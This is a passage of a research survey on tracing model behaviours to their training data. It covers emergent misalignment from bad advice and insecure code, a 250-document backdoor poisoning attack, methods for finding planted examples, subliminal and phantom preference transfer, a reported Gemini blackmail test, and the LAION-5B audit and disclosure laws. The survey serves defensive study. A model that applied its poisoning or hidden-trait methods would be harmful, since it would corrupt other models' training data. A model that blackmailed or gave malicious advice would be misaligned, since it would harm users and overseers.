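| With words replaced by unrelated ones | 39.1% | 30.5% | 44.4% |
| Inside a role-play | 42.9% | 50.1% | 62.5% |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7% | 47.0% | 59.2% |
| Indirectly | 12.0% | 14.5% | 17.7% |

SteerFuse combines a text search with a comparison of the target model's internal representations of the document and the answer. ScoringModel is a small network trained on examples with known sources to match answers to documents. Its success rate falls from 77 percent on plain questions to an average of 46 percent on the reworded ones. Some of that drop may come from the chat models, which may misinterpret an indirect question and give an answer that is in none of the articles.

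An auditor would probably do worse than the last column, because ScoringModel was trained on answers from 80 percent of the articles, and nobody has a list of answers and their true sources for a real pretraining corpus. The text-search column also overstates what an auditor could expect. It uses whichever of 11 searches did best for each model and kind of question, and an auditor wouldn't know which one to choose. With Llama 3.1 8B, for example, one search that used only the answer found the source 4 percent of the time for plain questions and 37 percent when words had been replaced. Adding the question to the same search changed those figures to 33 and 13 percent.

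The comparison includes no influence functions. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier warn that a high rank doesn't definitively establish causation. Their test measures only corroborative attribution. It can't show whether the model learned the fact from the original or from one of the rewordings, because the model trained on both.

### When simpler methods do as well

Influence methods take more computation than simpler methods, so an auditor will want to know when they are worth using. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on three tasks: choosing useful training data, finding toxic examples and tracing facts.

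Data selection tests have no planted source and instead measure whether a model improves after training on the selected text. A classifier that picks out educational web pages raised a one-billion-parameter model's average score on seven tests to 50.6 percent, compared with 50.3 for gradient similarity and 49.8 for random text. Gradient similarity used about ten times as much computation. In fine-tuning, comparing the model's internal activity on different texts also did better than LESS, the gradient-based method that Goodfire adapted. Because all the methods performed so close to random selection, an auditor can learn almost nothing about tracing from this task.

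The toxicity test is closer to an audit. Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones and tested how well each method ranked the unsafe ones first. In a harder version, the harmless data included refusals of toxic requests, which resemble the unsafe examples in style. The scores below are for Llama 3.1 8B. A score of 1 is perfect, and random ranking would score below 0.01.

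| Method | Ordinary harmless data | With refusals added |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, a classifier of harmful text | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Similarity of internal activity | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| LESS | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.57 | 0.44 |

EK-FAC was too demanding to run on this model. On a one-billion-parameter Llama, its score fell from 0.61 to 0.33. The attribution methods often misclassified refusals as unsafe examples, presumably because both discuss the same harmful request. WildGuard evaluates the reply and can distinguish the two. One of the three sets of unsafe examples came from WildGuard's own developers, which may inflate its score, but Meta's Llama Guard did nearly as well. An auditor should probably start with a classifier if a good one already exists for the harm.

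To test fact tracing, Jiao and colleagues changed names in the supporting documents, for instance from Microsoft to Google, so that a method couldn't succeed just by matching words. For the one-billion-parameter Pythia, the attribution method LESS placed 50 percent of the supporting documents in its top 50. Comparing the model's internal activity found 38 percent, and keyword search found 31 percent. They conclude that attribution consistently beats the simpler methods on this test, but their figures for the 8-billion-parameter Llama don't support this. Gradient similarity and internal activity both found about 63 percent, and LESS found only 49 percent. Attribution methods seem most useful when the source and the answer share few words, and even then the advantage may disappear in a larger model.

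### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and others fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that the models also began giving malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming. This was the first reported case of emergent misalignment. Training on bad medical, legal or career advice can have the same effect, while training on good advice about the same subjects doesn't. Researchers therefore know that the bad dataset is the source, but not whether every example in it matters equally.

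Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues investigated this in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (September 2026), using the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They started from the checkpoint that follows supervised fine-tuning and trained it on 5,900 examples of bad advice about cars, careers or education, one subject at a time. They then asked the model 44 unrelated questions, ten times each, and had another language model judge the answers. Before this training, over 95 percent of the answers were acceptable. After training on the career advice, about 45 percent were misaligned.

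To find the responsible examples, the team used Bergson, starting from the model's own graded answers. They weighted each answer by how its score compared with those of other answers to the same question, which helps separate what made an answer harmful from what all the answers shared, such as being in English. They then used EK-FAC to rank the training examples by their estimated influence on the difference between higher- and lower-scoring answers. They removed the top or bottom 20 percent and retrained the model 12 times, using four random starting points and three orders of the data. They repeated this with the examples ranked by WildGuard's estimate of how harmful each one was.

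| Career advice removed before retraining | Misaligned answers, ranked by influence | Misaligned answers, ranked by WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Random 20% | About 45% | About 45% |
| Top 20% | About 40% | No significant change |
| Bottom 20% | Almost 55% | About 47% |

The influence ranking contains information that WildGuard's does not. The pattern also held for the other two subjects. A simpler comparison of gradients did nearly as well as EK-FAC. The team computed influence with the same questions it used to test the models, which could have inflated the result, but the results were similar when it used only half of the questions for the ranking.

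Still, removing the most influential fifth of the data eliminated only about a ninth of the misaligned answers. Another experiment helps to explain why. Training on a random 5 percent of the examples, about 295, produced slightly more misalignment than training on the whole set. The examples are so redundant that no small group of them can be the only source, and a developer who wanted to prevent the behaviour would have to remove nearly all the bad advice.

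The examples at the top of the ranking were often absurd. One told a job applicant to explain a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. Those at the bottom were more often just unhelpful, such as one advising an experienced engineer to take a beginners' course. The team scored the examples for wrongness, overconfidence and other qualities, but none of these predicted influence well, and they say they have no convincing explanation for why some examples have more influence than others.

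Paulo and colleagues also trained a model on an equal mixture of good and bad advice. WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, while EK-FAC made more mistakes. Yet removing the examples EK-FAC ranked highest reduced misalignment slightly more than removing WildGuard's. Counting only how many bad examples a method finds can therefore underrate a method that finds the ones that contribute most to misalignment. The probes in *Concept Influence* also did well on half-and-half datasets like this one, and the fastest scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with 1,161 seconds for an influence function.

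An auditor can't safely use influence scores computed on a different model. For Olmo 3, scores computed on Qwen or Llama models usually had a weaker effect than scores computed on Olmo 3 itself. On the career and education data, rankings from different training runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, but rankings from some pairs of different models were negatively correlated.

### From insecure code to harmful replies

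Tracing is harder when the harmful behaviour and its source have nothing obvious in common. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) studied two models that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. They compared the gradients of the models' harmful replies with those of 6,000 insecure programs and 6,000 closely matched secure ones. Between one program of each kind, the insecure one had the gradient more similar to those of the harmful replies 86.5 percent of the time for a Mistral model but only 60.4 percent for a Qwen model, where guessing would give 50 percent.

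The Mistral result is impressive because a program with a security hole looks nothing like a reply about ruling the world. But both models had trained on the insecure programs and not on the secure ones, so their familiarity with the insecure programs may explain some of the difference. For Qwen, the method also put the wrong program first 40 percent of the time, which is too often to identify any single example as the source.

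The same team used a small Qwen model to score all 939,343 fine-tuning examples in Tulu 3, which took about an hour on eight H100 chips. They removed the 20 percent most similar to unsafe replies and trained three other models on the rest. Jailbreaks from a standard test then succeeded against a small Olmo 2 model 41 percent of the time, down from 48 percent. When a language-model judge chose what to remove, the rate was 46 percent. Scores from one model were evidently useful for others here, although Paulo and colleagues found poor transfer. But Reddy and colleagues removed data that was far more varied, and they only needed to divide it roughly.

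In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origins of emergent misalignment in pretraining. They used sparse autoencoders to find features that become more active in misaligned models. When they artificially strengthened one of these features in an otherwise well-behaved model, up to 62 percent of its answers became misaligned. They then searched a million web documents from Dolma 3 for the ones that most activated such features, and many of the documents they found were about villains, manipulation and domination.

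Training on these documents didn't reliably reproduce the behaviour. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6 percent, in a model that also gave incoherent answers 32 percent of the time. Training on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same documents raised misalignment to 10.4 percent, with few incoherent answers, compared with 4.0 percent for questions and answers based on random documents. Both the content and the form of the training data therefore seem to matter.

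This falls well short of finding the source. Meta, Google and Alibaba haven't published the training data for these models, so Vetter and colleagues used Dolma 3 as a stand-in, and nobody knows whether the models were trained on those documents. The team acknowledges that its evidence is correlational and that it couldn't afford the direct test of adding or removing such documents during pretraining.

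### A backdoor from 250 documents

An attacker might also plant harmful documents in a corpus, for example to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that 250 planted documents were enough to make models of every size tested produce gibberish in response to a trigger, while 100 were not. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and used proportionally more text for the larger ones. For the largest model, the 250 documents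 made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens.

Gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a more harmful one would need more documents. They also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the post-training that turns a model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor. They have shown that a very small group of documents can cause a behaviour in a large model, but not yet that an attacker could use this to make a commercial assistant dangerous.

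Planted documents are in one way the ideal case for an auditor because, unlike ordinary biology papers, they are the only source of the behaviour. Finding and deleting them should therefore remove it.

### Finding planted examples

In *f-INE* (2025), researchers added biased instructions on two political subjects to a small fine-tuning set and ranked all the examples by influence. For one subject, the top 20 percent of the ranking contained over 60 percent of the planted instructions, compared with 44 percent for another method, LESS. Choosing at random would have found 20 percent.

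*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results. The same group had found that influence functions failed to pick out harmful examples. Their alternative, representation gradient tracing, records the model's internal activity at the end of each training example's prompt, and how its activity at the start of the reply would have to change to make that reply more likely. It then ranks the examples by how closely both match the same measurements for the bad reply under investigation.

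Researchers planted 250 bad examples among 4,750 harmless ones and fine-tuned three chat models on the mixture. The table shows, for Llama 2 7B, how many of the 250 top-ranked examples were planted.

| Method | Harmful examples | Backdoor examples |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 5% | 5% |
| Influence function | 10% | 6% |
| LESS | 24% | 7% |
| Representation gradient tracing | 98.8% | 99.8% |

The new method also took 22 minutes on this model, while the influence function took 20 hours. But the backdoor test is easier than it looks, because the researchers began with prompts that contained the trigger, and every planted example contained it too. An auditor who already knew the trigger could find all 250 examples with a text search in seconds. The harmful examples differed from the harmless ones in subject and tone. Li, Zhao and colleagues also planted 100 factual errors among 900 harmless examples,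 and 88 to 98 percent of the method's top 100 results were planted errors. However, all the errors in a set made the same substitution, such as sodium for silver. No test seems to have involved searching a whole pretraining corpus for planted documents.

### How many false alarms an auditor could tolerate

As a share of the 1.26 billion unique documents in Dolma 3 Mix, 250 documents are

250 ÷ 1,260,000,000 ≈ 0.00002 percent

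or about one in 5 million. It is uncertain whether 250 would be enough in a corpus of this size, since Souly and colleagues' largest models trained on 260 billion tokens, less than a twentieth as many as Dolma 3 Mix contains. In the test of representation gradient tracing, one example in 20 was planted, a concentration about 250,000 times as high.

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless documents that a method wrongly flags. Even a tiny rate produces many false alarms when there are over a billion harmless documents. The table assumes that the method catches all 250 planted documents.

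| False-positive rate | Harmless documents flagged | Share of flagged documents that are planted |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.6 million | 1 in 50,000 |
| 0.06% | 800,000 | 1 in 3,200 |
| 0.01% | 130,000 | 1 in 530 |
| 1 in 130,000 | 9,750 | 1 in 40 |
| 1 in 5 million | 250 | 1 in 2 |

Representation gradient tracing's near-perfect scores correspond to the second and third rows. In the harmful-example test, about 3 of the 4,750 harmless examples appeared in its top 250, a false-alarm rate of 0.06 percent. In the backdoor test, the rate was 0.01 percent. If either rate held for the whole corpus, false alarms would far outnumber the planted documents.

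An auditor with enough staff to read 10,000 flagged documents could tolerate a false-alarm rate of about one in 130,000. For a flagged document to be as likely as not to have been planted, the rate would have to be one in 5 million. Existing tests are far too small to show that a method is this accurate. By a standard statistical rule, a method would have to produce no false alarms on about 15 million harmless documents to give 95 percent confidence that its rate was below one in 5 million.

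Counting only the documents that two methods both flag could reduce false alarms. If one method wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless documents and another 0.02 percent, and their mistakes are unrelated, only one harmless document in 5 million will be flagged by both. In practice, the two methods would probably make mistakes on the same unusual documents, so the rate would be higher.

A developer who only wants to clean the data can accept far more false alarms, because nobody has to read what a filter deletes. Removing 1 percent of the corpus would probably do little harm, since the *Deep Ignorance* filters removed far more. The filter also wouldn't have to catch every planted document. Catching 150 of 250 would leave 100, too few to create the backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. However, an attacker who expected such a filter could plant more.

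Ordinary hazardous knowledge is also much more common in a corpus than a planted backdoor. If about 1 percent of a corpus concerns biological threats, as the rough estimate for *Deep Ignorance* implies, about half the documents flagged by a method with a 1 percent false-positive rate would be correct matches. Looking for a class of biology papers is therefore realistic, but an auditor looking for a saboteur's 250 documents needs some other clue. The most useful clue would be the trigger, because without it the auditor may never see the bad behaviour and would then have no output to trace.

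## OLMo 3 behaviours that survived the removal of suspected data

Unlike a researcher who hides bad examples in a dataset, an auditor studying a habit that a model picked up in ordinary training can't be sure there is something to find, because the habit may not come from any small group of examples. In 2026, Rosser and Lee tried to trace seven of Olmo 3's behaviours to their training data and remove those behaviours. They succeeded with only one, the refusal of harmful requests.

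### Seven behaviours and four ways to trace them

The researchers studied supervised fine-tuning, starting from the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 checkpoint produced by mid-training. To make repeated training practical, they used about 25,000 examples, 1 percent of the open dataset, and trained a small LoRA adapter instead of the whole model.

The study examined behaviours that became more common after this training: using bold type, presenting both sides of a question, citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism, leaning liberal, favouring the Chinese Communist Party's positions, telling distressed users that their feelings were valid, and refusing harmful requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers to 100 questions for each behaviour.

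| Method | What earned a training example a high score |
|---|---|
| Probe | The model's internal activity resembled its activity on answers written to show the behaviour |
| Activation comparison | Fine-tuning had shifted the model's activity on the example in the same direction as on questions that bring out the behaviour |
| EK-FAC | A large estimated influence on the behaviour |
| Language-model judge | Gemini 3 Flash thought the example could encourage the behaviour |

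For each method and behaviour, Rosser and Lee deleted the top 10 percent of examples, trained a new adapter on the rest, and compared it with one trained after random deletion. They then repeated this with the top 25 percent. For most behaviours, no method clearly beat random deletion. Refusal did become less common, and the probe and the judge reduced it most.

The phrase "your feelings are valid" was especially hard to remove. Only 50 of the 25,000 examples, about 0.2 percent, contain "valid" along with a word like "feelings" or "concern", yet deleting 2,500 examples didn't make the model say it any less. The methods may have missed some of the 50. The judge, for instance, was told to ignore the topic and look for indirect signs such as deference and hedging. Deleting all 50 with a keyword search would be a more direct test.

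The model cited ethical frameworks less after the researchers deleted the data the probe ranked highest, but this does not show that the deletion worked. That training run had barely turned the model into an assistant, and its scores on every other behaviour were also similar to the mid-trained model's.

The adapter is also only a rough copy of the real Olmo 3. It gave a usable answer as an assistant 49 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for the version that Ai2 fine-tuned on the full dataset. Deleting the suspected data might affect some of these behaviours differently in a fully trained model.

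### A control with risky financial advice

Rosser and Lee checked whether the methods worked at all by using them to find a known source. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless conversations. They used each method to select 6,000 examples to delete. GPT-4o then judged the retrained models' answers to eight questions, with 100 answers per question.

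| Examples deleted | Misaligned answers | Financial examples among the 6,000 deleted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.72% | – |
| Random | 13.94% | 3,019 |
| EK-FAC's choice | 12.15% | 4,249 |
| Activation comparison's choice | 6.14% | 4,058 |
| Probe's choice | 2.65% | 4,583 |
| Judge's choice | 0.00% | 5,837 |
| All the financial advice | 0.00% | 6,000 |

The judge and the probe worked very well. EK-FAC barely beat random deletion, and with 800 answers per model, chance could easily explain the difference. EK-FAC also removed more of the bad advice than the activation comparison did but left twice as much misalignment. Perhaps it missed the most harmful examples, though single training runs can vary a lot.

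This control makes it unlikely that the judge and the probe failed on the other behaviours because they were broken. But the control was an easier task, because half of the data was bad and a language model can readily recognise reckless financial advice. It is much less clear what an example that teaches a liberal lean would look like.

### Coding examples and bold type

If a habit came from a small group of examples, a model trained without them shouldn't acquire it. Rosser and Lee trained one adapter only on coding problems and another only on reasoning and science problems. Most of the behaviours appeared anyway, including the liberal lean and the both-sides answers. Bold type and the validation of feelings were weaker, and refusal didn't increase.

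Refusal returned when the coding data included the 25 percent of examples that the judge or the probe had ranked highest for refusal, so these examples are enough to teach it, at least as a group. This fits with Goodfire's success in tracing the opposite behaviour, compliance with harmful requests, through preference pairs.

The researchers also edited the data. Bold type is easy to find because asterisks mark it, so they removed the asterisks and trained the model again. Just as many of its answers contained bold type as before. This measure counts every answer with any bold, so it would miss a drop in the amount of bold per answer.

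### Spread thinly, or learned earlier

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations. Fine-tuning may teach the behaviours through small effects spread over nearly all the examples. Or the model may have learned them earlier, as part of the character of an AI assistant, which fine-tuning only brings out.

Deleting examples can't easily show whether each one teaches a little of a habit or simply makes the model act more like an assistant that already has it. Suppose, using an invented formula, that a model trained on n examples shows the habit in 80 × (1 − 2^(−n/2,500)) percent of its answers. With all 25,000 examples, the figure is 79.9 percent. Deleting 10 percent of them lowers it to 79.8 percent, and deleting 25 percent lowers it to 79.6 percent. Even with only 5,000 examples left, it would be 60 percent. Either explanation could produce this curve.

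The coding test is also inconclusive, since coding answers could contain faint traces of every behaviour. The mid-trained model provides better evidence. It often fails to act as an assistant, which makes its behaviours look weaker than they are. When Rosser and Lee started its reasoning with "Okay," or counted only its usable answers, its scores moved towards the fine-tuned model's on every behaviour, and some gaps disappeared. Sizeable gaps remained for bold type, the validation of feelings and refusal, the same three behaviours that were weaker after training on code.

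In another test, researchers cut off an answer from Ai2's fine-tuned model just before a behaviour appeared and had the mid-trained model continue it. For most behaviours, the mid-trained model continued much as the fine-tuned model did. The exceptions were refusal and the validation of feelings, so fine-tuning seems to have taught those two. Deleting the suspected data weakened only refusal, so an auditor who knows the stage at which a model learned a behaviour may still be unable to find the examples responsible.

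Olmo 3's mid-training data is a plausible earlier source of these behaviours because it contains instructions and worked reasoning. It also includes Tulu 3, which supplied part of the fine-tuning data. Rosser and Lee therefore repeated some of the work on the model from before mid-training. They had to fine-tune it for four times as long before it became a coherent assistant, but it then showed mostly the same behaviours.

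Deleting the suspected data worked somewhat better from this earlier starting point, particularly for reducing how often the model validated feelings. Training only on a narrow subject also reproduced less of the full model's behaviour than it had before. Both results suggest that mid-training had taught the model part of its character as an assistant. However, models that showed less of a behaviour were often worse assistants overall, so some of the improvement may not be real. Deletion also still worked less well than the researchers had expected, so mid-training can't be the whole explanation. Some of the habits may come from pretraining, or their causes may be spread across the fine-tuning data after all.

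### Readers' objections

One reader of the study tried a quick replication with Claude's help and found that removing bold type from the right examples did reduce the model's use of it. The reader says the original test removed bold only from the coding data, whereas Rosser and Lee describe removing it from the training data in general. If the reader is right, the original test's failure to reduce bold type is much weaker evidence about the rest of the dataset.

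The reader also couldn't reproduce the large rise in bold type during fine-tuning, from 29 to 96 percent of answers. In the replication, the mid-trained model already used bold in 69 percent of its answers when given the usual chat formatting. That would suggest the model had learned much of the habit before fine-tuning, but the reader did manage to reduce it, which suggests the fine-tuning data mattered too. The reader cautioned that the replication might contain subtle errors and asked for the experiment's code.

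Another reader raised the overlap between Olmo's mid-training and fine-tuning data. The researchers agreed and said this was why they had repeated key experiments on the earlier model. A third reader thought the study's title was somewhat misleading. One of the researchers replied that they associated data filtering with post-training, and agreed that the work had no bearing on pretraining. The study therefore doesn't contradict the results of *Deep Ignorance*.

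### Swapping answers instead of deleting them

Deleting suspected data also failed in a larger model family. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported on three traits of Gemini 3 Flash. The model expresses negative emotion when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong, doubts that the year is 2026, and resorts to blackmail in a highly contrived test.

The team had reason to suspect supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* had found that Gemini models that had only been through pretraining and SFT scored about the same on safety tests as the finished models, so reinforcement learning seemed to change little.

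To find out which part of the fine-tuning data mattered, the team trained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's open dataset, paired with answers written by different teacher models. The blackmail and the doubts about the date persisted when the teacher was Gemini 3.1 Pro. They did not persist with Olmo's original answers, and answers from two Chinese models gave a similar result. Since the prompts were the same each time, the answers must have made the difference. Negative emotion depended much less on the teacher.

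The team then looked for the prompts that mattered most. For 734 of the 10,000, Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date.

| The 734 prompts | The other prompts | Doubts about the date |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Olmo's answers | Yes |
| Olmo's answers | Gemini's answers | No |
| Deleted | Gemini's answers | Yes, almost unchanged |

Blackmail followed the same pattern for 540 prompts that had led to role-play. So a small set of answers could be enough to cause a behaviour, yet deleting that set had almost no effect. Google DeepMind suggests that related behaviour from the remaining answers "leaks in" to fill the gap. A model with no examples of how to treat a date may copy the general manner of Gemini's other answers. Olmo's answers provide examples of treating dates normally.

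The swap therefore has the same weakness as Goodfire's reversed labels. The first row of the table is better evidence, because there Gemini's answers to the 734 prompts produced the doubts on their own, though they are not the only source. Blackmail seems to have had even more sources, since using Gemini's answers for just 89 prompts about refusal, less than 1 percent of the data, also increased it.

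### Traits in data that doesn't appear to contain them

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and others reported in 2025, is the most extreme kind of thinly spread cause. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers, then train a student model on the rest. The student sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal.

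Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. In their tests, it disappeared when they trained all the parameters instead of a LoRA adapter, and it depended heavily on the system prompt. A student model that had acquired a preference for wolves mentioned them in 50.4 percent of its answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training. Without a system prompt, it mentioned them in only 12.9 percent, compared with 8.9 percent before training.

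Later evidence contradicts the claim that LoRA is necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found the effect in a small Pythia model after training all its parameters. It also found a much weaker effect between models that had started from different random parameters or had trained on different text. The paper counted the students that favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did.

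| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia models with different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo models with different starting parameters and corpus | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also reports much weaker transfer between different models. Google DeepMind had argued that subliminal learning couldn't explain its results, because the two Gemini models had started from different parameters. Tang and colleagues' work weakens that argument, although a small model's preference for an animal is very different from blackmail.

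Tang and colleagues also tested what carries the preference. They replaced every number in the sequences with a random one, preserving only how often each number tended to appear. In Pythia, 40 to 92 percent of the effect survived, compared with 5 to 36 percent in OLMo. The surviving part lies in the frequencies across the whole dataset, so ranking individual sequences would be the wrong way to trace it, however accurate the method. Demonstrations of subliminal learning also usually need tens of thousands of examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026).

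*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect with ordinary text. A model with a hidden preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, wrote short answers to everyday prompts. The researchers removed every answer that seemed to reveal the preference, but models from other families, including OLMo 2, still acquired it from the remaining answers.

Further filtering didn't help much. Word-frequency checks and language-model judges flagged less than 6 percent of the remaining answers, even when the researchers told them what to look for. In one case, having another model reword every answer cut the share naming the favoured person from 78 to 24 percent. That is more than the "marginal reductions" Draganov and colleagues describe, but it didn't eliminate the preference. The strength of the preference depended on the proportion of the dataset that came from the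 biased model, whereas Souly and colleagues created backdoors with a fixed number of documents.

Nobody has yet identified the features that carry these preferences. A *Phantom Transfer* researcher, commenting on Rosser and Lee's study, suggested that both effects come from cues scattered through the text that bring out a particular persona. Rosser and Lee's team leaned towards a simpler explanation, that each answer slightly favours the target in a way a real expert might notice. If so, such an expert would find the bias in almost every document.

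### Auditing a behaviour with no short list of sources

Training data may still have contributed to a behaviour that survives the deletion of suspected examples. The ranking may have missed the source, the remaining examples may have been enough to teach the same behaviour, or the model may have learned it at an earlier stage of training. Published checkpoints help auditors check the last possibility, as long as they get the earlier model to act as an assistant before comparing it with the later one.

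*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) describes a case in which a language-model check removed one example out of 1,200, and the rate of unsafe behaviour in one retrained model rose from 8.8 to 27.8 percent. The researchers attribute a jump of that size to random variation between training runs. An auditor who made only one comparison could have concluded that removing the example caused the rise. Auditors therefore need repeated runs and random deletions for comparison.

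Sometimes an auditor can trace a behaviour only to a stage of training, or to the model that wrote the answers. Testing the finished model may also reveal more than searching its data. When Draganov and colleagues directly questioned models that had a hidden preference, a judge noticed something odd every time, compared with 30 percent of the time for a clean model. The same questions were much less effective when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

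Even a complete release may not contain the origin of a behaviour. According to Google DeepMind, two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, generated the Olmo answers used in its experiments. Their weights are public, but their training data is not. An auditor could show that Olmo 3 had picked up a behaviour from one of them, but could not search that model's training data for the source.

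## Disclosure laws, the LAION-5B audit and what data access can support

In December 2023, an outside audit led the non-profit LAION to withdraw LAION-5B, its open dataset of 5.8 billion links to captioned pictures on the web. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported that the dataset included links to child sexual abuse material. LAION had compiled it for training image models, and developers had used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator.

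### Known images in LAION-5B

Thiel, who worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, relied mainly on PhotoDNA, a tool that reduces a picture to a fingerprint that barely changes when the picture is resized. Child-protection organisations keep lists of fingerprints from known abuse images, so the researchers could find matches without looking at the pictures. They also checked for exact copies of known files, searched for pictures similar to the matches, and ran image classifiers. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, they reported the matches to the authorities' clearing house in the US, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where possible.

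The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reported that the researchers examined over 32 million entries, about half a percent of LAION-5B, and thought their count of suspected images was probably far too low. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* gives that count as 3,226, of which outsiders confirmed 1,008.

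The confirmed images made up about one link in 5.8 million. A set of 250 planted documents would be about as rare in Dolma 3 Mix, and no attribution method could reliably find them. Thiel could find the images because other organisations had already identified them and kept their fingerprints. Nobody has a similar list of fingerprints for a saboteur's documents or for the text that teaches a model virology.

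LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023 and reissued it the following August. LAION (2024) reports comparing the dataset with 16.2 million fingerprints from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, as well as some from Thiel. LAION removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Stanford had confirmed.

LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links no longer work, but that bound covers only images these organisations already knew about. LAION also matched only exact files, so it would have missed altered copies. It may still have removed some of those when it deleted about 65 million other entries that both an automatic filter and a keyword search had flagged.

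The audit showed that the images were in the dataset, but not what any model had learned from them. The Stanford report, in a passage quoted by 404 Media, says the images may not have strongly affected a model's output, because a model can combine concepts it has learned separately. The researchers thought the images probably had some influence, but they did not test this by training a model without the images.

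LAION had to remove illegal images whether or not they affected a model. But a virology paper is legal and useful to many people, so an auditor who wants a developer to delete it needs evidence of what the model learns from it.

Stanford also recommended that companies stop distributing image generators trained on LAION-5B where feasible. Runway later removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from the hosting site Hugging Face, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). But Fortune (2023) noted that it was not always clear which generators derived from the dataset. An auditor who finds a fault in a public dataset can't tell which models it affects unless developers disclose what they trained on.

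### What the EU and California require

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU to publish a summary of its training content, even if the model is open source. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the details. The summary covers every stage of training, and providers must:

- choose one of three size bands, which for text are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion
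- name each large public dataset, meaning one that exceeds 3 percent of the public data they used of that type
- list the web domains they scraped most heavily, down to the top 10 percent (smaller companies can list fewer)
- name any models on the market that they used to generate synthetic training data
- describe how they removed illegal content.

Providers need only describe most licensed and private data in general terms, and they don't have to give the exact mix or identify individual works. The size bands are so broad that the *Deep Ignorance* models and Olmo 3 fall in the same one, although Olmo 3 trained on more than ten times as much text.

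California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data for systems released since January 2022 (Goodwin, *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect*, 2026). The summary must cover 12 categories, including the sources of the data, whether it contains personal or copyrighted material, and how the developer cleaned it. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trace how lawmakers weakened the bill after industry objections. An early version required "a description" of the datasets. Later amendments changed this to a "high-level summary" and let developers give general ranges instead of exact counts.

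| | EU summary | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025 for new models; August 2027 for older ones | January 2026 |
| Format | Official template | Developer's choice |
| Individual documents | Not required | Not required |
| Enforcement | European AI Office, since 2 August 2026 | No agency named; probably the state attorney general |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $2,500 per violation |

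The AI Office can also request documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and order corrective measures, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes new tools for complaints and whistleblowers. The whistleblower tools could be very important, because an employee may be the only person who knows that a summary is false. The office will not check the training data work by work for copyright compliance, according to the European Commission's *Recital 108*.

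### How companies have complied

Large companies ignored the EU requirement until enforcement approached. In March 2026, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summaries that followed the template. The researchers had found only five summaries to assess, mostly from open-source developers, and four passed. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the grading method.

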